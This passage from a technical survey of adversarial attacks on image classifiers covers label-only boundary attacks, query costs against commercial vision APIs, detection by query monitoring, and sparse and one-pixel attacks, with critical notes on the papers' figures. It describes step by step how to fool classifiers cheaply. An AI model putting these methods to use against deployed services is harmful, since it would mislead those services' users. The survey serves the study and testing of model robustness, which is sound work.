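Binary search can estimate g(v), the distance to the decision boundary along direction v, when the label changes only once along the ray. The attack then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. OPT estimates the gradient of g by tilting the ray slightly and measuring the distance again, which takes a binary search for each tilt. Sign-OPT checks only whether a tilted ray reaches the boundary sooner, and combines the results from about 200 random tilts into one update.

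For L-infinity budgets, RayS searches only directions in which every value moves by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every value moving up, divides the image's values into blocks, and reverses one block at a time, keeping each reversal that shortens the distance to the decision boundary. After trying every block, it halves the block size and repeats.

ADBA saves queries by comparing two reversals without measuring either distance exactly. It tests both at the shortest distance found so far. If only one causes a wrong label, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it reduces the distance until one no longer does or it reaches its limit on reductions. If neither does, it keeps the previous direction.

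*Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which finds a better starting direction without querying the model. DPAttack divides the clean image into blocks, breaks each block into wave patterns, and measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block. It then generates noise with the same variation and keeps only the sign of each value. On a ResNet-50, the decision boundary was an average L-infinity distance of 0.078 away in this direction, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for ordinary random noise.

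DPAttack then refines the direction much as ADBA does, but it flips the signs of whole runs of neighbouring values that have the same sign. A photograph with about 150,000 values has only about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
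|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack gains most of its advantage in the first hundred queries, when its better starting point matters most. HopSkipJump hardly improves between 500 and 5,000 queries, so it may have been poorly suited to this query budget or to the settings used.

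The gains were also small on adversarially trained networks. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and 21.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.0% and 20.0% for ADBA. Differences of this size could be due to chance, since only 200 images were used.

Liu and colleagues argue that the start works well because networks are most sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in clean images. Their measurements support this for a vision transformer, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.93. For ResNet-50, the correlations are above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, which they describe as the most important channel. The start clearly works on ResNet-50 too, so this explanation is probably incomplete, and the block-like shape of the noise may also matter.

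Some label-only attacks also use a surrogate's gradients to choose their directions. Liu and colleagues note that these attacks can need fewer queries but lose much of this advantage when the surrogate differs greatly from the attacked model.

### Price, speed and incomplete answers

Commercial services charge for queries. Guo and colleagues give Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price as $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that rate, the attacks would cost roughly as follows:

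| Attack | Queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| NES, chosen label, labels only | 2.7 million (median) | $4,050 |
| One full gradient by finite differences, 224 by 224 | 301,056 | $452 |
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 (average) | $185 |
| NES, chosen label, all scores | 11,550 (median) | $17 |
| SimBA | 1,665 (average) | $2.50 |
| DPAttack | 180 (average, limit of 5,000) | $0.27 |
| Square Attack | 73 (average) | $0.11 |

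The budgets, goals and networks differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. But price alone would no longer stop someone who wants to change any label on an undefended model. Rate limits have a similar effect. At ten queries per second, 2.7 million queries take about three days, and 73 take about seven seconds.

Real services also return less information than a laboratory model. Google Cloud Vision gave scores for a varying number of top labels, and the scores did not add up to one. Guo and colleagues therefore defined success as removing the three original top labels, and SimBA did this for 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries ($7.50) per image. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack, which uses only the returned labels, succeeded on 75% to 100% of images across four commercial services, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. A photograph often has several acceptable labels on such services,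 so a changed label may be a milder error than on ImageNet.

Rounding is a problem for attacks that measure tiny differences. If a probability moves from 0.8402 to 0.8398 and the service reports whole percentages, both answers are 84% and the measured slope is zero. The submitted image may be rounded too, which can erase the changes ZOO makes, since it changes a pixel value by only 0.0001 at a time, far less than one brightness step. The Square Attack is less sensitive to both kinds of rounding because it makes large changes, and label-only attacks don't need scores.

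### Monitoring the queries

Query attacks submit many versions of almost the same picture, which few ordinary users do. A service can keep compact fingerprints of recent images and raise an alarm when too many match. Liu and colleagues tested several earlier label-only attacks against Blacklight, a monitor of this kind. Blacklight detected one attack in 95% of attempts and the others every time. It caught HopSkipJump after only nine queries.

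Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection, so the results do not show how well monitoring works against an attacker who expects it. The operator also has to set the alarm so that harmless series of similar pictures, such as video frames, don't trigger it. Monitoring can't detect a transfer attack before the finished image arrives.

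## Attacks that change only a few pixels

A sparse attack limits how many pixels change, but usually not how much each one changes. The attacker must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

### Why gradient steps stall

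Choosing which pixels to change would be easy with a linear classifier and two classes, because no pixel's effect depends on the others. The attacker could find the most damaging colour for each pixel, rank the pixels by effect and change the top k. The choice is harder in a deep network, where changing one pixel alters the effect of the rest. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, while a sparse attack may make large ones, such as turning a black pixel white.

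A limit on the number of changed pixels also makes the set of allowed perturbations non-convex, meaning that the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. This can't happen with an L2 or L-infinity budget. For example, if one perturbation changes only pixel A and another only pixel B, their average changes both and breaks a one-pixel budget. A search that stays within the budget therefore can't move gradually from A to B.

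Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to L0 budgets. Their version, PGD₀, takes a gradient step, keeps the k pixels that have changed most and restores the others to their original values. Suppose the budget is one pixel in a grey image. Pixel A has already changed by 0.5, and the next step adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. PGD₀ keeps A's total change of 0.6 and undoes the change to B. The same thing happens at the next step, although changing B has three times as much effect as changing A by the same amount. Larger steps would let B overtake A, but the gradient poorly approximates the effect of large steps.

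### Greedy choices and linear estimates

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, choose pixels with a saliency map. For a target label t, let a be the rate at which t's score rises as a pixel gets brighter, and b the combined rate for all the other labels:

saliency = a × |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and 0 otherwise

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the rates of two pixels at a time. One pixel might have a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a saliency of about 26.6.

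The attack turns the best pair white, recalculates the map and repeats until the network outputs t or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. It never reverses a change, so a poor early pair still counts towards the 14.5% limit. Checking every pair is also slow for large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 11 billion pairs of values.

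On MNIST, the attack produced the chosen label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to 349 people online. The participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, accuracy fell to 71%.

Nina Narodytska and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan's local search (2016) uses no gradients. It makes extreme changes to randomly chosen pixels, keeps the few that most reduce the correct label's score, then tries pixels near them. The search quickly exploits a sensitive area but can miss a useful pixel elsewhere in the image.

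SparseFool, which Apostolos Modas, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard introduced in 2019, minimizes the L1 size of the perturbation, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, instead of the number of changed pixels. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundary as flat. The smallest L1 change that reaches a flat boundary alters the value with the largest weight first, and alters the next only if the first reaches its limit. Suppose the lead is 2, the three largest weights are 3, 2 and 1, and each value can change by at most 0.5. Changing the first value by 0.5 removes 1.5 of the lead, and changing the second by 0.25 removes the rest, so the third doesn't need to change.

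### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's attack, CornerSearch, starts by testing every pixel individually. For each pixel it tries only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1, the corners of the colour cube. This takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 photograph. If a classifier's margin were linear in the pixel's colour, one of these corners would always be the best choice, but in a real network an intermediate colour may sometimes work better.

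If one of the single-pixel changes alters the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it ranks them by how far each one raises a wrong label's score relative to the correct label's, with a separate ranking for each wrong label and one for any wrong label. It then combines changes from the top N of a ranking at random, picking the change in place i with probability

(2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first-ranked change has a 1.99% chance of being picked at each draw, and the last has a 0.01% chance. The attack tries 1,000 combinations of two pixels per ranking, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to a limit. It draws each combination independently, so a bad early choice doesn't affect later ones, and a graphics processor can test many combinations at once.

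The comparison below used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and one network design. The local search figures come from its original paper because its code and networks were unavailable. The Pointwise Attack starts from a misclassified image and restores as many of the original pixels as it can while keeping the image misclassified.

| Attack | Attacker uses | MNIST: success, average pixels | CIFAR-10: success, average pixels |
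|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Weights | 99.6%, 83.9 | 100%, 54.5 |
| Local search | Scores | 91.4%, 17.6 | 97.3%, 38.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Weights | 87.9%, 46.0 | 100%, 16.6 |
| SparseFool | Weights | 100%, 19.4 | 100%, 16.1 |
| Pointwise Attack | Labels | 92.4%, 8.8 | 100%, 4.6 |
| CornerSearch | Scores | 97.4%, 9.2 | 99.6%, 2.8 |

CornerSearch changed a median of two pixels on CIFAR-10. A limit of 50 pixels slightly lowers its averages, because images that would need more count as failures. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it succeeded on 93.3% of images instead of 100% and took about 55 times as long.

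### Hiding the changes in texture

Because changed pixels stand out most in smooth areas, Croce and Hein made a second version of CornerSearch that limits each change according to the surrounding pixels. For each colour value, they calculate the standard deviation of that value and its two neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically. They take the square root of the smaller result, call it σ, and allow only

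new value = (1 + λσ) × old value, with λ between −κ and κ

The attack uses κ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10. In a textured area where the smaller deviation is 0.04, σ is 0.2, so a value of 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.46 and 0.54. In a perfectly smooth area, σ is zero and the pixels cannot change. They also cannot change along a clean horizontal or vertical edge, because the values vary across the edge but not along it. All three colour channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel mostly gets lighter or darker and keeps roughly the same hue.

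Attacks are much weaker when they have to hide their changes. With 10 pixels of any colour, CornerSearch reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88.4% to 2.2%. With 100 pixels under the texture rule, it reduced accuracy only to 52.4%, and a PGD version of the same attack reduced it to 27.6%. Croce and Hein call the changes imperceivable based on example images, not a test with viewers.

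### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, removed the expensive first stage. Their attack is a random search much like the Square Attack, and each attempt takes one query:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one a random corner colour.
2. Query the model and record the score margin.
3. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
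4. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give them random corner colours. The other changed pixels keep their colours.
5. Query the model. Keep the new image if the margin is lower, and otherwise return to the previous one.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attack swaps fewer pixels in steps 3 and 4 as the run progresses. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, it swaps seven or eight at first, four after 50 queries and one after 4,000.

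Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The figures are the shares of all images that the network mislabelled after the attack:

| Attack | Attacker uses | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, adapted to ImageNet | Weights | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| CornerSearch (100 images, 600,000 queries) | Scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
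| PGD₀ | Weights | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS (10,000 queries) | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

These shares include the roughly one quarter of all images that the networks misclassified without any attack. On the images the networks had labelled correctly, Sparse-RS had success rates of 97.6% and 94.6%, with medians of 88 and 150 queries. The table implies success rates of about 83% and 76% for PGD₀ on those images, so the gap between the two attacks is somewhat wider than the table's shares suggest. With 150 pixels and a limit of 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS also made the networks assign a randomly chosen label to 98.2% and 95.6% of images, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD₀.

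### How a search without gradients can win

Sparse-RS does better than the gradient attacks of its time, even though they use the classifier's weights and it doesn't, because those attacks made poor use of the weights. Having the weights can't be a handicap, since an attacker who has them can also run Sparse-RS.

Random search suits the L0 problem because it needs only a way to generate allowed candidates, and swapping pixels always produces one. Each query measures the actual effect of a full colour change, which the gradient can only estimate. The search also applies the full change to a new pixel at once, whereas the change to pixel B had to build up gradually under PGD₀.

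The attack doesn't need the best k pixels either, only k good ones. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with d inputs that are each either 0 or 1, swapping one input per query. The expected number of queries until all k changed inputs are among the m most useful is

(d − k) × k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

With 50,176 inputs, finding 50 from the most useful tenth would take about 2,300 queries, compared with more than 50,000 to measure every input separately. The formula is exact only for a linear classifier, but it explains why a few thousand queries can be enough.

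Random search is also useful when gradients are hard to compute. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run 50 steps of gradient descent from 1,000 starting points to classify each image, so calculating a gradient through the whole process takes too much computation. When their designers tested them using the Pointwise Attack with 12 pixels, the classifiers got 31% and 23% of images wrong. Sparse-RS raised those error rates to 55% and 51% on a sample of 100 images.

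### Sparse attacks with labels alone

Viet Quoc Vo, Ehsan Abbasnejad and Damith Ranasinghe introduced SparseEvo in 2022. It needs only labels, whereas Sparse-RS needs scores to decide which swaps to keep. Like the Boundary Attack, SparseEvo starts with an image that already has a wrong label. It represents each candidate as a list with a 1 for each pixel from the starting image and a 0 for each pixel from the original.

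The attack keeps a small population of these lists. It combines them, switches some of the 1s to 0s at random, and queries the model with the resulting image. If the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original than the worst member of the population, the new list replaces that member. The number of changed pixels gradually falls. Every changed pixel takes its colour from the starting image, so SparseEvo never searches for colours. This makes the search much simpler, but a poor starting image may force it to change more pixels than necessary.

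### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the number of changes smooth enough for a gradient to follow. In place of an exact count they use

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as zero. The attack minimises the sum of these counts, divided by the number of values in the image, plus a penalty of at least 1 while the label is correct. The penalty is larger than any possible reduction in the count, so the attack first searches for a wrong label and then for fewer changes. It doesn't need Carlini and Wagner's search for the constant c.

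The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes, so after every step the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold slightly when the label is wrong and lowers it when the label is correct. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, zeroing the small changes reduced the median number of changed values from 3,070 to 32, out of 3,072.

σ-zero counts colour values, so a pixel can count up to three times, and its budgets are not comparable with the pixel budgets above. With 100 values on 1,000 ImageNet images, the networks mislabelled these shares after each attack, including images they got wrong from the start:

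| Attacked network | Sparse-RS | sPGD (better version) | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 89.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 81.1% | 85.6% | 94.7% |
| XCiT vision transformer, adversarial training | 45.9% | 66.3% | 78.8% |

Part of the transformer's apparently much greater robustness than the ResNet-50 comes from its higher accuracy on clean images (72% against 63%). Among images that each network classified correctly before the attack, σ-zero succeeded on roughly 71% for the transformer and 92% for the ResNet-50. The remaining gap may come from the training recipe as much as from the architecture.

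Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries in this test. When it was given 10,000 and σ-zero was given five times as many steps, Sparse-RS still had a lower success rate on the transformer, 48.8% compared with 77.3%. The ranking sometimes changed when the attacks were allowed to alter fewer values. With a limit of 24 values on one robust CIFAR-10 network, Sparse-RS had a success rate of 82.9% and σ-zero 80.9%.

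### Sparse-PGD

In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) fix the number of pixels that can change, k, and choose those pixels separately from their colours. Their attack, sPGD, stores a colour change for every pixel and a score for how useful changing that pixel would be. It applies the colour changes only to the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it adjusts the colour changes by the sign of the gradient, as in ordinary PGD, and moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss.

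One version of sPGD adjusts the colours of only the k selected pixels. The other also adjusts the colours of unselected pixels, so that a pixel can already have a useful colour when its score puts it in the top k. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, sPGD replaces the scores with random ones. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each.

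With a budget of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, the attacks left these robust accuracies:

| Training | Clean | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | sPGD (better version) | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes of 8/255 | 87.4% | 25.2% | 6.1% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Against L2 changes of 0.5 | 90.6% | 22.5% | 12.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Against L1 changes of 12 | 80.7% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
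| Against PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| Against sPGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against large changes to a few pixels. Of the two best attacks, sPGD is stronger on the networks trained against L2 and L1 changes, while Sparse-RS is stronger on the network trained against L-infinity changes.

The last two rows show that testing a defence with the attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. The network trained against PGD₀ appears to keep 61.1% accuracy under that attack, but it keeps only 4.9% under Sparse-RS. The network trained against sPGD is far more robust, yet Sparse-RS still makes it misclassify about 20% of test images that sPGD leaves correctly classified. Gradient masking is a possible cause.

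### Combining gradients with random search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) ranks sPGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. On standard robust CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as Sparse-AutoAttack did, though Sparse-AutoAttack has the advantage of combining three attacks. Cinà and colleagues found σ-zero ahead of sPGD in 17 of 18 comparisons, but they counted changed colour values rather than changed pixels. Changing a second colour in the same pixel adds to the first count but not the second, so σ-zero's objective doesn't favour concentrating changes in a few pixels.

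The 2026 paper's own attack uses the gradient to propose pixels, then measures each change's effect on the loss to decide whether to keep it. The same kind of direct test made Sparse-RS effective.

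## The one-pixel attack and its evolutionary search

An attacker who can change only one pixel has to choose just its position and colour, without searching for pixels that work well together. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search had already changed single pixels, but only as a first stage before changing about 30. According to Su and colleagues, nobody before them had measured how often one pixel is enough.

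Their targeted attack solves

maximise p_t(x + δ), subject to at most one changed pixel

where p_t is the probability of the target label t. Changing one pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image along three of its 3,072 coordinates, as far as the valid range allows. The attack is score-based.

### Five numbers for one pixel

Each candidate perturbation is a list of five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The candidate (13, 14, 250, 40, 20), for example, turns the pixel in column 13 and row 14 bright red. On CIFAR-10, the number of possible candidates is

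1,024 positions × 256³ colours ≈ 17.2 billion

At ten queries per second, trying them all on one image would take about 54 years.

Su and colleagues instead use differential evolution, a general search method that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the differences between existing ones, without any gradient. The attack works as follows:

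1. Create 400 random candidates. Draw each position evenly from the whole image, and each colour value from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
2. Query the model with each candidate's image and record its fitness. For CIFAR-10, the fitness is the target label's probability, which should rise. For ImageNet, it is the correct label's probability, which should fall.
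3. For each candidate in turn (the parent), pick three different candidates a, b and c at random and make a child: a + 0.5 × (b − c).
4. Query the model with the child's image. The child replaces its parent only if its fitness is better.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, or until a stopping rule applies.

The factor of 0.5 in step 3 is the scale factor, usually written F. One update looks like this:

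| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| b | 14 | 20 | 250 | 90 | 10 |
| c | 8 | 16 | 150 | 70 | 50 |
| b − c | 6 | 4 | 100 | 20 | −40 |
| Half of b − c | 3 | 2 | 50 | 10 | −20 |
| Child | 13 | 14 | 250 | 40 | 20 |

The May 2019 version of Su and colleagues' paper gives this update as a + 0.5 × (b + c), whereas standard differential evolution uses the difference between b and c. In the example, the sum would give (21, 30, 400, 110, 70), and no pixel can have a red value of 400. Adding positions and colour values, which are never negative, would also push the children towards one corner of the image and towards white. The plus sign is evidently a misprint, and the final version of October 2019 has a minus sign.

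### Why the search uses differences

The step size adjusts automatically because it depends on the difference between b and c. In the first generation, b and c are usually far apart, so the child can land on a distant pixel with a very different colour. Later, when many candidates have gathered around the same few pixels, the differences are small and so are the steps. For example, if b and c are two columns apart, the child is one column away from a. The Square Attack instead needs a fixed schedule to get from large changes to small ones.

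Calculating new pixel positions from the coordinates of existing ones makes sense only if pixels near a vulnerable pixel are often vulnerable too. If vulnerable pixels were scattered randomly, a position halfway between two of them would be no better than a random position.

Many versions of differential evolution also include crossover, in which the child takes some of its numbers from the parent. Su and colleagues leave this out, so the child's only link to its parent is that they compete for the same place in the population. This one-to-one competition keeps the population varied, because a strong child can remove only one weaker candidate. In many other evolutionary methods, the best candidates compete with the whole population, and their offspring may take it over within a few generations. The search would then concentrate on one part of the image before properly trying the others.

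The starting colour values are drawn with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, so nearly a third of them fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips these values to that range, they become exactly 0 or 255, as in the corner colours that CornerSearch uses. The program also has to round positions to whole pixels, since half the difference between two positions may not be a whole number.

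In the first version of the paper, Su and colleagues mention another advantage of differential evolution, which is that it can work when there is no gradient to follow. Their classifier sometimes gave one label a probability of 1 and every other label 0, which left the gradient flat, but a few generations of the search were enough to change these probabilities. The search can get past such a plateau because it keeps making large changes even when the probabilities stay the same. Until one of those changes has an effect, however, all the candidates have the same fitness and the search is no better than random guessing.

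### When the search stops

For targeted attacks on the Kaggle images, described below, the search stops when the target label's probability exceeds a threshold, which is 50% in the May 2019 version of the paper and 90% in the final one. The average confidence that Su and colleagues report for successful attacks, between 65% and 79%, fits the 50% threshold better. On ImageNet, the search stops when the correct label's probability falls below 5%, and the attack counts as a success if some other label then has a higher probability.

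On CIFAR-10, a full run of 100 generations takes about 40,000 queries, or one for every 430,000 possible candidates. Su and colleagues kept the same settings for ImageNet photographs, which they resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Those images have about 50 times as many pixels, which raises the number of possible candidates to 865 billion.

As with Sparse-RS, a small number of candidates can be enough because the attack needs only one that changes the label. Su and colleagues expect a larger population or more generations to raise the success rates, so their results are closer to a lower bound on how many images have a vulnerable pixel than to a measurement of that number.

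### Success rates

Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. AllConv shrinks the image with convolutional layers instead of pooling layers, Network in Network adds one-pixel filters between larger ones, and VGG16 is a deeper standard design. They tested these networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on 300,000 images from a Kaggle competition, some of which were rotated, clipped, blurred or marked with a few bad pixels. They also attacked AlexNet on ImageNet.

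For the Kaggle images, they chose 500 at random for each network and aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn. An untargeted attack counted as successful if at least one of the nine targeted attacks worked. For the original test set, they used 500 images for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, all correctly labelled before the attack. The table gives the figures from the May 2019 version:

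| Network | Clean accuracy | Kaggle, any wrong label | Kaggle, chosen label | Original, any wrong label | Original, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 85.6% | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| Network in Network | 87.2% | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 4.93% |
| VGG16 | 83.3% | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 6.00% |

On AlexNet, which had a clean accuracy of 57.3%, the untargeted attack succeeded on 16.04% of images.

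The untargeted rates are two to three times as high on the Kaggle images, which are noisier and include some the networks had already misclassified. The hardest network to fool was VGG16 on the Kaggle images and AllConv on the original ones. With 500 images, each untargeted rate is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the gap between VGG16 and Network in Network on the original set could be due to chance, but AllConv's lower rate probably isn't.

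The AlexNet result is much less certain. Su and colleagues give the sample as 150 images in the May 2019 version and 105 in the final one. No whole number of successes out of 150 or 105 gives the reported 16.04%, although 17 out of 106 does. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 24%.

These results differ between versions of the paper, so anyone quoting them should name the version. In the final version, whose abstract matches the journal's, Su and colleagues lower Network in Network's untargeted rate on the Kaggle images to 71.66% and VGG16's targeted rate to 16.48%. The targeted rates on the original test set fall to 3.41%, 4.78% and 5.63%. The average of the three untargeted Kaggle rates, which the abstract reports, falls from 68.36% to 67.97%. The first version gave 73.8%, and surveys still repeat 70.97% from another superseded version. Neither 2019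 abstract includes the average for the original test set, which is only 29.7%.

Su and colleagues also compare their attack with two earlier ones. On the original test set, changing one pixel fooled Network in Network on 35.2% of images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search reached 97.89% by changing 33 pixels, and the fast gradient sign method reached 93.67% by changing every pixel. Su and colleagues write that one pixel is enough for most natural images, which their Kaggle results support but the 35.2% rate in this comparison does not.

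On the original set, they measured untargeted success both by searching directly for any wrong label and by counting how many of the 300 images in the targeted test reached at least one target. The count gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% for the three networks, close to the rates in the table. The direct search took far fewer queries, at most about 40,000. According to the May 2019 version, each targeted search on this set used 300 candidates and 50 generations, or 15,000 queries, which makes 135,000 for all nine targets.

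### Confidence, queries and the size of the change

Successful attacks on the original set gave the wrong label an average probability of only 54% to 60%. One would expect this if the search stopped as soon as the wrong label overtook the correct one, which is the rule in the final version.

On AlexNet, the wrong label's average probability was 22.91%, which shows that the network had low confidence in it. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack had made the probabilities nearly uniform over all the labels. But a uniform output over 1,000 labels would give each one 0.1%, and the wrong label had more than 200 times that.

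The average costs and changes were as follows:

| Network | Queries | Generations | Change per colour value (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 16,000 | 40 | 123 |
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 31 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 | 145 |
| AlexNet | 25,600 | 64 | 158 |

At Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price, this many queries would cost about $19 to $38 per image. The averages are for the queries needed to produce an adversarial image, and a search that fails uses all 40,000.

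The changes are very large. A pixel value in the middle of the range can move by at most 128 in either direction, so an average change of 123 to 158 means the attack usually picks colours close to the extremes. Su and colleagues describe the number of changed pixels as a measure of how perceptible an attack is, but they admit in the first version of their paper that a careful viewer can notice the changed pixels in one of their examples.

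### Which labels a pixel can produce

Success depended heavily on the pair of labels. On the Kaggle images, altering one pixel often changed the label from cat to dog but hardly ever to automobile. Dogs and cats were a vulnerable pair on the original images too. The final version of Su and colleagues' paper reports that the attack could move an image to an average of 1.5 to 2.1 of the nine wrong labels, depending on the network. In a rare case, the attack moved a dog image to all nine on AllConv, each with a probability close to 100%.

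For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, but there were exceptions. On the original images, it often caused ships to be classified as aeroplanes but seldom the reverse. On the Kaggle images, it easily made Network in Network misclassify ships but rarely made it classify other images as ships. Su and colleagues suggest that a class like this may occupy a long, thin region of the image space. Its own images would then lie close to a boundary, but an image from another class would have to be changed in just the right direction to enter the region.

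The exceptions differed from network to network, so they probably reflect how each network learned the task more than how ships look. Su and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to exploit them. The cat and dog pair is more useful to an attacker, but confusing the two is a milder error than most.

### Three pixels, five pixels and random guesses

The same search can change several pixels if each candidate holds five numbers per pixel. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate against AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53% and the targeted rate from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%.

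Five pixels did no better than three in the untargeted attack, which is odd because a five-pixel budget allows every three-pixel change. Su and colleagues write in the experiment description that both tests used AllConv, but their results caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test. If the caption is right, the two results are not directly comparable. The five-pixel search may also have been less effective because it had to choose 25 numbers instead of 15 with the same population size. In the first version of the paper, the untargeted success rate rose from 73.8% with one pixel to 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five.

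To find out whether the evolutionary search was worth the trouble, Su and colleagues also tried random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images:

| Network | Differential evolution | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common in the first two networks and rarer in VGG16, where a guided search helps most. How much it helps depends on how many guesses the random attack had, which their description leaves unclear. They write that the random attack tried 100 random changes per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, twice the maximum their settings allow for differential evolution.

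The number of random guesses strongly affects the chance of success. If one in 1,000 possible changes to an image alters its label, 100 guesses would find one about 10% of the time, while 40,000 would almost certainly find one. If the random attack had only 100 guesses, much of the gap in the table may come from the number of queries rather than the search method. Differential evolution also had nine searches for each image, one per target label. If the random attack had 80,000 guesses, the VGG16 result is strong evidence that the evolutionary search finds pixels that guessing would miss.

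Random changes gave a higher average confidence in the wrong label on AllConv than differential evolution did (87.73% versus 79.40%), but this doesn't make them the better attack. They probably succeed mainly on the easiest images, whereas differential evolution also succeeds on harder ones, where the classifier is less confident in the wrong label.

### The 2018 follow-up

The original attack used only one form of differential evolution and did nothing to keep the colour change small. In *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), the same team addressed both points. They concede there that a one-pixel change can hardly be imperceptible, because the whole strength of the attack is concentrated in one place. They therefore allowed five pixels, and added the size of the change to the fitness:

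fitness = 0.25 × p_y + 0.75 × C, where C = (R + G + B) / 256

Here p_y is the correct label's probability, and R, G and B are the changes in red, green and blue. Lower values are better. The search still used a population of 400 candidates and ran for up to 100 generations.

The search was supposed to stop once the fitness fell below 0.007. Even with p_y at zero, that requires R, G and B to add up to less than 2.4 brightness levels, far below the changes the attack made. The search must therefore almost never have stopped early, which explains why the runs used the full 40,000 queries on average.

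They first varied the scale factor F on AllConv, using 500 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Scale factor F | Success rate | Average change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.63% | 20.32 |
| 0.5 | 71.46% | 24.66 |
| 0.9 | 72.00% | 25.71 |

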